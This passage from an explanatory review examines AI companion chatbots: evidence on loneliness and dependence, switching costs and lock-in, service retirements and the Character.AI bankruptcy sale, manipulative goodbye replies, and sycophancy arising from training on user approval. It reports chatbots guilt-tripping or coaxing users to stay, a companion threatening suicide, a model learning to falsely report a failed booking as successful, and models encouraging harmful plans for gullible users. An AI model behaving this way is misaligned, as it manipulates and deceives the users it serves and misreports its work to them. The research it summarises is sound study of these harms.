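Participants who talked for longer each day were lonelier, saw people less and depended more on the chatbot, with the strongest association for emotional dependence. This finding gets the most attention, but it is a correlation, because the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and the type of conversation and let participants choose how long to talk. Lonely people may have talked more. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend their evenings with a companion chatbot.

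The randomised comparisons gave mixed results on whether humanlike chatbots make people more dependent. At average levels of use, people who had the engaging voice became less emotionally dependent than people who typed, and no lonelier. Fang and colleagues found that people disclosed more in text, perhaps because typing is more private than speaking, or because users can imagine whatever voice suits them. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones did, but Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics increased reliance by almost 9 points compared with political ones. The different comparison groups may explain the conflict, but together the trials don't establish that confiding in a chatbot makes people depend on it.

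Taking the AI away tests displacement more directly. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (November 2026), a randomised trial, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to stop using AI, one group for two weeks and the control group for one day. Going without AI reduced loneliness and increased social interaction. Most participants used AI for practical tasks and information, not company, so giving up a companion probably doesn't explain the result. Perhaps they asked a colleague or a sister for advice when they would normally have asked ChatGPT.

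This is the best evidence so far that ordinary use displaces some human contact. However, participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The most dependent users may have refused, and for them stopping would be hardest and its consequences least predictable.

Over longer periods, only observational evidence exists. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active Character.AI users and, about a year later, surveyed 439 of them again, 108 of whom no longer used chatbots at all. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people had less human interaction. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but no correction can fully make up for losing almost two thirds of a sample. The same pattern could also arise if people kept their companions when their lives were getting worse and stopped using them when their lives improved. An earlier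 survey, *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), found no significant direct link between the length of companion sessions and loneliness. People who used companions more did have smaller social networks, but the survey could not establish which came first.

The benefits for users are easier to find in the short term. De Freitas and colleagues reported relief from loneliness. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm models slightly improved people's mood after each conversation, but the improvement shrank over the month. By the end, warmth had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing, and the trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small average effect. The 21-day trial also found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships.

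Averages like these can hide people who gain a lot and people who are harmed. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed emotional topics for a month ended up in marginally worse emotional health (0.06 of a standard deviation) than people who discussed politics. They were about as well off as people who had talked to the AI only once, while the politics group had improved. So people who confided in the AI seem to have missed out on an improvement more than they were harmed. This gives a provider accused of exploitation a partial defence, since most of its users aren't being hurt. It also weakens the claim that users stay because the product is making their lives better.

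### Evidence from forums and chat logs

US surveys cited by Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, found that 12% of teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Researchers are unlikely to run a trial that tries to make teenagers dependent on chatbots, so they study what teenagers write. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and extracted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts that teenagers had probably written. The posts describe companions as a source of comfort and recognition, and as a way to practise for real relationships. They also describe neglected schoolwork, withdrawal from friends, difficulty stopping, and guilt or grief even among writers who knew the AI was artificial.

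According to Namvarpour and colleagues, users become attached because the companion responds to what they have just written, keeps a history from one conversation to the next, and appears to be somebody. An outage or a forgotten name can upset users so much partly because it disrupts one of the features that made the companion seem like a partner.

The study doesn't show how common any of this is. Its search gave extra weight to posts that mentioned attachment along with distress or trouble in the poster's social life, and the study then selected quotations about dependence and difficulty stopping. A teenager who writes stories with Character.AI and has no such trouble would probably not appear in it. A language model also guessed the ages, and in a check on 1,000 posts it missed about a quarter of those it should have caught.

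Nguyen and colleagues avoided some of these problems by reading conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They distinguish *reliance*, turning to an AI for emotional support, from *overreliance*, in which that reliance becomes compulsive, crowds out other support or weakens the person's independence. At least one behaviour associated with overreliance appeared in 63% of the 114 conversations, but in only about 10% of the users' messages. Harm was visible in 12 conversations (10.5%). Most conversations with a warning sign therefore contained no visible harm, and the researchers argue that providers should respond to recurring patterns rather than single remarks.

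These numbers could be off in either direction. Of the 303 people in the original survey, 167 agreed to share their chats, and people with the most painful histories may have kept them private. A lost friendship also shows up in a transcript only if the user mentions it. Half of the histories with usable dates covered no more than a couple of hours, which is too short to watch dependence develop.

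Self-reports also have a weakness that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Lonely people look for AI companions, but companions may also make people lonelier, and a questionnaire or Reddit post can look the same in both cases. Users know best how much they would miss an agent, but they are much less reliable on whether it caused their isolation, because they don't know how their lives would have gone without it.

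### Switching costs and lock-in

A *switching cost* is the money, time, data and attachment a user loses by leaving one service for another. Users are *locked in* when this cost is high enough to keep them with a provider they would otherwise leave. A simple model shows how much lock-in can be worth to the provider.

Suppose a user pays p a month for their current agent, a rival charges q, and the user is thinking T months ahead. Staying costs Tp. Leaving costs Tq plus the switching cost, s. The user does better to leave when

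T(p − q) > s

A provider can charge up to s/T a month more than its rival and still keep the customer, where s is the switching cost and T is the number of months the user looks ahead. If the switching cost is $150 and the user looks 12 months ahead, the largest premium is $12.50 a month.

Suppose $90 of the $150 is the trouble of teaching a new agent everything the old one knew, and the other $60 is attachment to the old one. If the provider lets users export their data in a form the rival can read, s falls to $60 and the premium falls to $5.

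| Months the user looks ahead | Maximum premium with s = $150 | Maximum premium with s = $60 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $25.00 a month | $10.00 a month |
| 12 | $12.50 a month | $5.00 a month |
| 24 | $6.25 a month | $2.50 a month |

The time horizon matters as much as the switching cost. Someone who looks two years ahead weighs that cost against two years of savings, while someone who thinks only about this month's bill weighs it against one month's and will tolerate a much higher price before leaving. Nora pays $20 a month when rivals charge $10. If she looks a year ahead and still stays, leaving must cost her at least the $120 she would save.

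Wu cites a similar argument by Engels (2016) about online platforms. People who can't take their data with them have less bargaining power when prices or services change, although the effect of portability on competition depends on the market. Exporting data also doesn't reduce the other obstacles to switching. Knox and colleagues point out that an AI companionship has no natural end, since the companion doesn't move away, grow old or lose interest. Ending it is always the user's decision. Replika users have described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion, and one worried about what would happen to theirs if they could never talk to it again. Some companions respond to a user's attempt to leave in ways that make it harder.

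The model's most serious omission is that a provider can take advantage of locked-in users in ways other than price. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so p and q are both zero for them and the formula implies that they will never leave. A provider could still use lock-in to show them more advertising, keep more of their data or let the product get worse. To cover these users, p and q would have to include every drawback of a service, as well as its price.

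The switching cost grows as the user confides more and settles into a routine, and the provider influences how fast. A provider that can't raise its price today can still design a warmer persona or make it awkward to export data, then raise the price next year. However, providers that expect to profit from loyal customers have a reason to compete hard for new ones with free versions and cheap first months. This returns some of the money to users as a group, but those who leave early benefit most, at the expense of those who have become attached.

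A user may also leave without switching to a rival, so the price can't exceed what the agent is worth to them. For Nora, that limit is $60 a month. Many people already use two or more chatbots and have therefore already borne much of the cost of switching. Few people could put a dollar figure on missing a companion, or would try to. The $150 is only illustrative, and no study has measured in money what leaving an AI agent costs people.

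### When the provider changes or ends the service

In the model, users decide whether to incur the switching cost. But when a provider removes a feature or closes a service, users incur that cost regardless and get nothing in return.

An early example came in February 2023, when Luka removed erotic roleplay from its companion app, Replika. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises a case study in which users understood the change as equivalent to their companion's death. They felt grief and betrayal, and treated the change as an ethical matter, although the company had presented it as a product update. The app and the companion's name and face remained, but many users no longer recognised the companion. Exporting their data would have helped little, because they had lost the companion's earlier behaviour, which only Luka could restore.

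When the companion app Soulmate shut down, how users experienced the loss depended greatly on what they thought they had lost. Lai describes research by Banks, who found that some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service. These users tended to see the companion as portable. Others believed it belonged to that one app and mourned it as they would a death. Leaving took the first group some hours of work, but no rival product could have replaced what the second group lost. Nguyen and colleagues add that some Soulmate users reported anxiety and trouble sleeping.

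OpenAI had never sold GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, as a companion. It had been the default in ChatGPT for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Most users lost access to GPT-4o, and thousands of people protested within hours. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

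Lai analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. One creative professional called the model a business partner and described losing it without notice as a heavy blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts and were all public and in English, so the percentages describe the protesters, not ChatGPT's users in general. The posts do show both emotional and material dependence on the same product. Lai also found that posts complaining of lost choice were more likely to protest in the language of rights, which suggests that users minded how OpenAI made the change as well as what it took away.

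From September 2025, ChatGPT could override the user's choice of model partway through an emotional conversation, and on 13 February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. Wu collected 61,846 posts from the whole campaign and concluded that a technically better successor doesn't necessarily replace the old model for people who relied on it. All the posts carried the campaign's hashtag, so the sample mostly misses people who switched to GPT-5 and liked it.

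OpenAI had reasonable arguments for the retirement. It said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models had better personalities and let users adjust their warmth. It had also said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance, and a version of GPT-4o was known for excessive flattery. Keeping a model available forever is a poor way to protect people if it encourages them to depend on it. But 0.1% of a service with hundreds of millions of users is still hundreds of thousands of people, and two weeks isn't long to rebuild a work routine or get used to losing a confidant. Users' only way to influence the decision was to protest, which had worked in August but failed in February.

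In October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. Its users may soon have a new provider, but the company warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if no suitable bid appeared. Subscriptions and billing continued, and users could export their data or delete their accounts.

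*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the proposed sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. It included private conversations, location-related data, and the internal risk scores the company had assigned to users it had flagged. The initial bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential. The proposed agreement didn't require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected and asked the court to at least exclude children's conversations.

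On 2 December, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, called the buyer a mystery company. The sale isn't final. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the court hearing is on 7 and 8 December, and the sale is expected to close around the end of the month. The company denies that the deal is a sale of user data to a data buyer. Under its terms, adult users' characters and chat histories will move with the platform so that these users can continue without interruption, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not.

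People who are attached to a character value continuity, and shutting the platform down would have hurt them more than a change of owner. But they now have to either let an owner they know almost nothing about take over their most private conversations, or delete their account and lose the character. Minors' data gets the protection that the attorneys general wanted, but those users will presumably lose their characters without being asked.

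The bankruptcy is also a reason to be careful with the switching-cost model. Character.AI had millions of users, many of them strongly attached, and it still went bankrupt amid what it called legal, regulatory and operational headwinds. The winning bid, which also covers the brand and the AI models, comes to less than $2 per American account. Losing users can be expensive for a provider even if keeping them isn't very profitable, and a provider in that position may be tempted to extract more from them or may shut down.

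## Emotional pressure to keep users talking

A user may quit a companion for good only once, but they end a conversation with it every time they put down the phone. Suppose Nora types that she is going to bed, and the companion replies that there is one more thing it wants to tell her. She could close the app and lose nothing, but she will probably ask what it is, and ten minutes later she is still awake.

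### How a goodbye becomes a cue

Most people close a chatbot without saying goodbye, but some say it first. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched logs of real conversations for 60 parting phrases, including abbreviations like "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing companion. The share was over half among the longest conversations. Part of this rise may be because longer conversations contain more words to match, but the most engaged users do seem the most likely to say goodbye.

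A user who says goodbye has told the system they've decided to leave, but is still there to read a reply. The reply can make leaving feel unkind, hint at something the user will miss, or refuse to accept the goodbye. Between people, it would be rude to leave without answering, and people bring the same manners to machines. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, cites decades of research in which people treated computers politely and then denied having done so. Reminding users that they are talking to software probably doesn't help much. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that very few users are unaware of this, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond.

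### The audit of six apps

To find out how often companion apps do this, De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular ones. The language model GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times per app, each time with a new account or a fresh conversation, and recorded the companion's reply to the goodbye. Two of them read all 1,200 replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

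The most common tactic, found in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%), or offered a reward for staying (16%). In 13%, the companion described physically stopping the user or said they weren't allowed to leave, and in 3% it carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. Some replies used more than one tactic.

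| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried advertising |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The study's most often quoted figure, 37.4%, is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The figure also counts "You're leaving already?" as manipulation, although a friend might say the same thing. Without replies that mild, about a quarter of the five apps' replies would still count as manipulation, and those are harder to excuse.

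Flourish shows that a company can build a companion that doesn't pressure users to keep talking. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit, and at the time it was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. This fits the theory that commercial pressure leads companions to pressure users to stay. But Flourish also differs from the others in its purpose and intended users, so we can't tell from one app which difference mattered. The rates don't consistently follow advertising either. Chai carried advertisements but had the lowest rate of the other five, and Replika, which carried none, had more than double that rate.

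The audit recorded real companions' replies to simulated users, each a stranger who left after four exchanges. But Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reports an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. The audit doesn't show how a companion responds to someone it has talked to for a year. It might be gentler, or its pleas might be better tailored to that person. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers also chose popular characters at random, so the rates for those apps partly reflect which characters they picked.

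### What the replies did to people

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether these replies keep people talking. They paid 1,161 adults to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4, and then told them to say goodbye. Jessie answered either with a friendly farewell or with one of five tactics copied from the audit. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

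All five tactics worked. After the friendly farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After the teaser, in which Jessie said there was "one more thing" to say, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. That is more than 15 times as many messages, mainly because hardly anybody answers a plain goodbye. The teaser added about 80 seconds and three or four messages averaging five words each. Some of these replies were almost automatic, since anyone who wanted to hear the one more thing had to ask for it. If the teaser kept working every night, the extra 80 seconds would add up to about eight hours a year.

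The researchers also asked participants how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each tactic's effect passed through those feelings. Curiosity helped to explain why the teaser worked. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not the extra time, apparently because annoyed people sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. The finding on enjoyment matters because a provider's best defence would be that people stayed for fun.

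These explanations are less certain than the effect itself. Participants rated their feelings after they had finished, so those who had stayed might have inferred from staying that they were curious. The questionnaire also did not measure politeness, which may well have been the most common reason for staying. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. Of these people, 75% repeated that they were leaving, 43% answered politely, 31% followed their curiosity and 15% objected. More than half of those who read that Jessie existed solely for them replied politely. After a companion described grabbing one person by the arm, that person offered to come back after 8 p.m., while another user replied less politely, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

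A follow-up study with 1,160 people compared conversations of 5 and 15 minutes, and the teaser worked equally well after both. This suggests that a teaser doesn't need an established relationship. It made people more curious (about 68 on a 100-point scale, compared with about 51 after a neutral farewell) but no happier to continue. The study provides little evidence about the other tactics, because it tested only the teaser, which relies on attachment the least, and because ten extra minutes of conversation would not have made anyone very attached to the chatbot.

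Guilt in particular may take more time to work. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a later paper by De Freitas, argues that companions which express distress appeal to the user's urge to care for others as well as their wish for comfort. An attached user who leaves therefore loses a source of comfort and abandons someone who seems to need them. The paper predicts that these tactics will keep attached users talking longer than strangers, but no experiment has tested this. The Replika users who felt guilty about "abandoning" their companions are some evidence for it, and Knox and colleagues add that companions can make the guilt worse by describing themselves as hurt or afraid.

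The experiments may exaggerate the effect in other ways. Participants had set aside time for a paid task and had no pressing reason to leave. They said goodbye because a pop-up told them to, and they had never talked to Jessie before. A companion that grabs the user's arm is startling the first time, but by the tenth evening the user may ignore it. People can also learn to recognise the tactic. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of the same research, curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they perceive an intention to manipulate them.

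### What it costs the provider

If users abandoned apps that pressured them to keep talking, providers would have a reason to stop the practice without being forced to. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a single exchange on an invented app, in which the user said goodbye and the companion replied. They then asked participants how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table shows their answers alongside the results of the experiment with Jessie.

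| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages (Jessie) | Further seconds (Jessie) | Intention to quit, out of 100 (invented app) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "One more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

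People who read the possessive and needy replies were more inclined to warn others about the app and to think that the company deserved a lawsuit. The teaser had the largest effect on behaviour but didn't significantly worsen any of these measures. When asked directly, people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they didn't seem to hold that against the company. A provider afraid of losing customers would therefore have reason to avoid the crudest tactics, but not the most effective one. De Freitas told Karpas that this is where regulators may need to define what is acceptable.

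These are opinions about one exchange on a fictional app, and people who say they would quit often don't. The teaser might also have looked worse if it had been compared with a warmer farewell. The neutral reply in this experiment was "Okay. That's all for now", which is rather curt for a companion and may be why even that reply scored 46.

Teasers also appear outside companion apps. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, reproduce a ChatGPT answer that hints at further information and offers to reveal it. *Dark patterns* are design choices that deceive or manipulate users against their own interests, and the report identifies 37 that could apply to chatbots. According to the report, ChatGPT and Claude frequently end their answers with a follow-up question or a suggested next step. Many of these are helpful. Someone who asks how to roast potatoes may welcome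 an offer to plan the rest of the meal. A reasonable test for a teaser is whether the reply withholds something it could have included.

### Pressure within longer relationships

A goodbye is easy to study because it happens at a definite moment, but over months of conversation the pressure can come at any time. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Some had used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and others had formed relationships with ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

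Chen and Hiniker use the term *relationship-based deceptive patterns* for interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interests and against their own. Hiniker and colleagues list seven: starting arguments, isolating users from other people, manufacturing intimacy, endless coaxing, soliciting care, excessive validation, and making users doubt their own judgment. Some of their examples come from the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and from test conversations with Character.AI.

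Some of the examples are mild. One participant told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that it now wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life got better, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. When a user mentioned a nine o'clock curfew, the companion replied that a few more minutes wouldn't hurt. Another participant was visiting her boyfriend when her companion sent a notification asking why she was with a person and not with it.

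Other cases are more serious. One participant wanted to break up with a Character.AI companion that insulted her and told her what to wear, but it said it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her enough that she is now scared to try another AI relationship.

In the case that looks most like exploitation, a woman's AI companion would argue with her and then block her, and she had to win it back. The app limited her free messages each day. She used them up quickly during arguments and then had to pay. If her account is right, the provider earned money from quarrels that its own product started. This doesn't show that anyone at the company planned it, because the daily limit also applies to cheerful conversations and people type more when they are upset.

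The participants also got things they valued, though the same message could both help them and press them to stay. One felt that his companion understood his autism better than his family did, and thought the $40 he paid was worth it. Another told his companion that he felt down, and its questions got him talking and made him feel better, but it then kept asking more. When a third said she wanted to go out and meet people, her companion encouraged her but added that she would always have it.

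The study can't show how common any of this is, because it included only sixteen people, who volunteered through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote. Some had already posted publicly about their relationships, and all of them chose which excerpts to share. But the study covers relationships lasting from one month to two years, which the experiments couldn't. Several participants said they felt obliged to reassure their companions. This makes it more likely that guilt explained nothing in the experiment because 15 minutes was too short for it to develop.

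### Whether anyone intends it

Manzini and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, so if nobody intended a companion to beg, its begging might not count as manipulation. Researchers who study interfaces usually avoid this problem. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) adopts a definition of dark patterns that covers any interface that benefits the designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. This definition works well for identifying harm, but intent still matters when deciding whom to blame and what to change.

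Some features are deliberate, because somebody had to program them. Rauh and colleagues examined five companion apps and found that one, HiWaifu, shows a pop-up suggesting similar characters every time a user closes a chat. Joshi and colleagues describe how Replika rewards users for logging in on consecutive days. They also criticise a ChatGPT message that suggests taking a break, because it puts "Keep chatting" on a large black button and the option to stop in small plain text. OpenAI presumably meant that message to help, so a deliberate design can still have an effect its designers didn't want.

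The source of the companions' own words is harder to trace. Language models learn from novels and online conversations, in which people often beg their lovers to stay. Users also write many of the characters themselves. The companion that threatened suicide was a user's version of a mentally ill character from a book. It may simply have been imitating the character faithfully, which would explain the threat but wouldn't excuse a provider for letting it through.

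A provider can also make a chatbot clingy without telling it to be, by selecting for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai did this. The company labelled past replies by whether the user had kept talking and trained a second model to predict the label. The chatbot then drafted several replies at a time, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted score. This made conversations up to 70% longer and increased the share of users who came back by more than 30%. In the simplest version, any reply that the user answered counted as a success, which would include a reply in which a companion grabbed someone's arm and they typed "weirdo", as one participant did to Jessie.

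Chai, however, had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that used them. It may have changed its methods in the two years between its paper and the audit, or its characters may have been less dramatic to begin with. Selecting for engagement is a plausible cause of manipulative goodbyes, but nobody has shown that it is the main one. De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open and don't know whether designers are aware of how often their products do this. Joshi and colleagues accept that the behaviour can emerge without anyone planning it, but argue that the differences between platforms point to design choices. The gap between 59% and zero supports their argument, but doesn't show which choices were responsible.

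Providers have less of an excuse for agents that plead with users to stay once they can easily find out about it. Ferguson's condition for exploitation is that the exploiter knew or ought to have known of the wrong, so it doesn't require a plan. A list of 60 phrases is enough to find many of the goodbyes in a company's logs, and two people were able to read and sort 1,200 replies. A provider that has seen its own figures and leaves the replies unchanged has chosen to keep them, even if the pleading began by accident.

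## Training on user approval

When Chai selected the replies that kept people talking, it used one version of a common method, training a model on how people react to it. A model trained this way can learn to take advantage of users even if nobody at the company wants it to. Suppose Nora tells an agent that she shouted at her sister and asks whether she was wrong. The agent could flatter her by saying she had every right, or it could tell her candidly that her sister was probably hurt and might welcome a call. If people tend to prefer the flattering reply, and training rewards what people prefer, the agent will flatter more often. The result is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

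### How a small preference becomes a strong habit

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The provider shows people pairs of replies to the same message and records which they prefer. It uses these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any reply a score called its *reward*. The provider then tunes the original model to produce replies with higher rewards, while penalising it for departing too far from its original behaviour.

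If this tuning works perfectly, the outcome follows a standard formula, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × exp(r/b)

Here r is the reply's reward, and a smaller b lets the model move further from its starting point. The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose Nora's two replies were equally likely before tuning, with a reward of 0.8 for the flattering one and 0.6 for the candid one, and b is 0.1. The exponentials are e⁸ (about 2,981) and e⁶ (about 403), so the tuned model gives the flattering reply about 88% of the time and the candid one about 12%.

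Those rewards could come from a slight preference. Reward models commonly assume that the probability that a rater prefers one reply to another is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference between their rewards. Under this assumption, a difference of 0.2 means that 55% of raters preferred the flattering reply. Tuning has turned that 55–45 split among raters into an 88–12 split in the replies users receive.

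The effect also depends on how often the model flattered people before tuning. The table shows the share of flattering replies after tuning with the same two rewards.

| Flattering replies before tuning | b = 0.5 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 36% |

Real training only approximates the formula, and real models choose among far more than two replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the general condition for sycophancy to increase, which is that agreeing replies have a higher average value of exp(r/b) than correcting ones. Under strong tuning, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can meet this condition, even if agreeing replies have a lower average reward.

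Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The replies that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger batch made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. Training on approval can therefore make a model more honest or less honest, depending on what the raters rewarded.

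### How much people prefer agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for a preference for agreeable replies in three datasets of human choices. When replies differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. The researchers counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user needed correcting or at least some pushback.

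Bhattacharjee and colleagues, working at Meta, conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them. That seems a fair description of the raters. But the formula can turn a 55% preference among raters into something the model does 88% of the time, so a weak preference isn't very reassuring if it also appears when users are wrong.

Whether ratings favour agreeable replies depends on who is rating. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public, while Community Alignment recruits raters in five countries to study differences in values. When users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, and Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also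 grades the reply, because that person probably holds the mistaken belief. Users who press a chatbot's thumbs-up button are grading replies to their own messages.

Providers also use language models instead of people as judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges told to value qualities such as empathy and social harmony. This model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judges gave those qualities less weight. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

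### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

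Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process did not test for it. It decided to trust the users' reaction over the testers' doubts. By Sunday 27 April it could see the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

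OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. Its explanation is the company's own early assessment, and it can't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed because several changes went out together. The trial with users was badly suited to catching the problem because it measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like sycophantic models. OpenAI probably noticed within days because the flattery was so blatant. A model that became slightly more agreeable with every update would be much harder to catch.

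### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Training on approval can also produce a model that treats most people well and a few people very badly. In the main demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the agent tried to book a ticket and failed. Users gave bad ratings when told about the error, so the agent learned to say the booking had succeeded.

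In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. Williams and colleagues made most users prefer sensible advice, but a small group gave high ratings to encouragement. This group's background information suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when the group was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while continuing to advise everyone else properly. It could still do this when the background information didn't mention gullibility.

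The formula helps explain why. It applies separately to each conversation, including whatever the model has been told about the user, so a reply that earns a low reward from most people can still become the most likely reply to someone who rates it highly. Averages hide this effect, and with 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

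Williams and colleagues used simulated users and built the weakness into the simulated users' ratings. Later evidence from real products or newer models supports parts of their account. In the GPT-4o update, the addition of real users' ratings coincided with a serious increase in flattery, though OpenAI describes the change as general rather than aimed at particular people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models in 2026 and found that putting a profile of the user directly before a message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Conversations with a different person also increased it, so the models weren't just tailoring their flattery to the user. None of this shows that a commercial model has learned to pick out vulnerable users, but it does mean that a low average rate of manipulation is poor evidence that those users are safe.

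### What sycophancy does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged the writer of every post to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so current ones may do better or worse.

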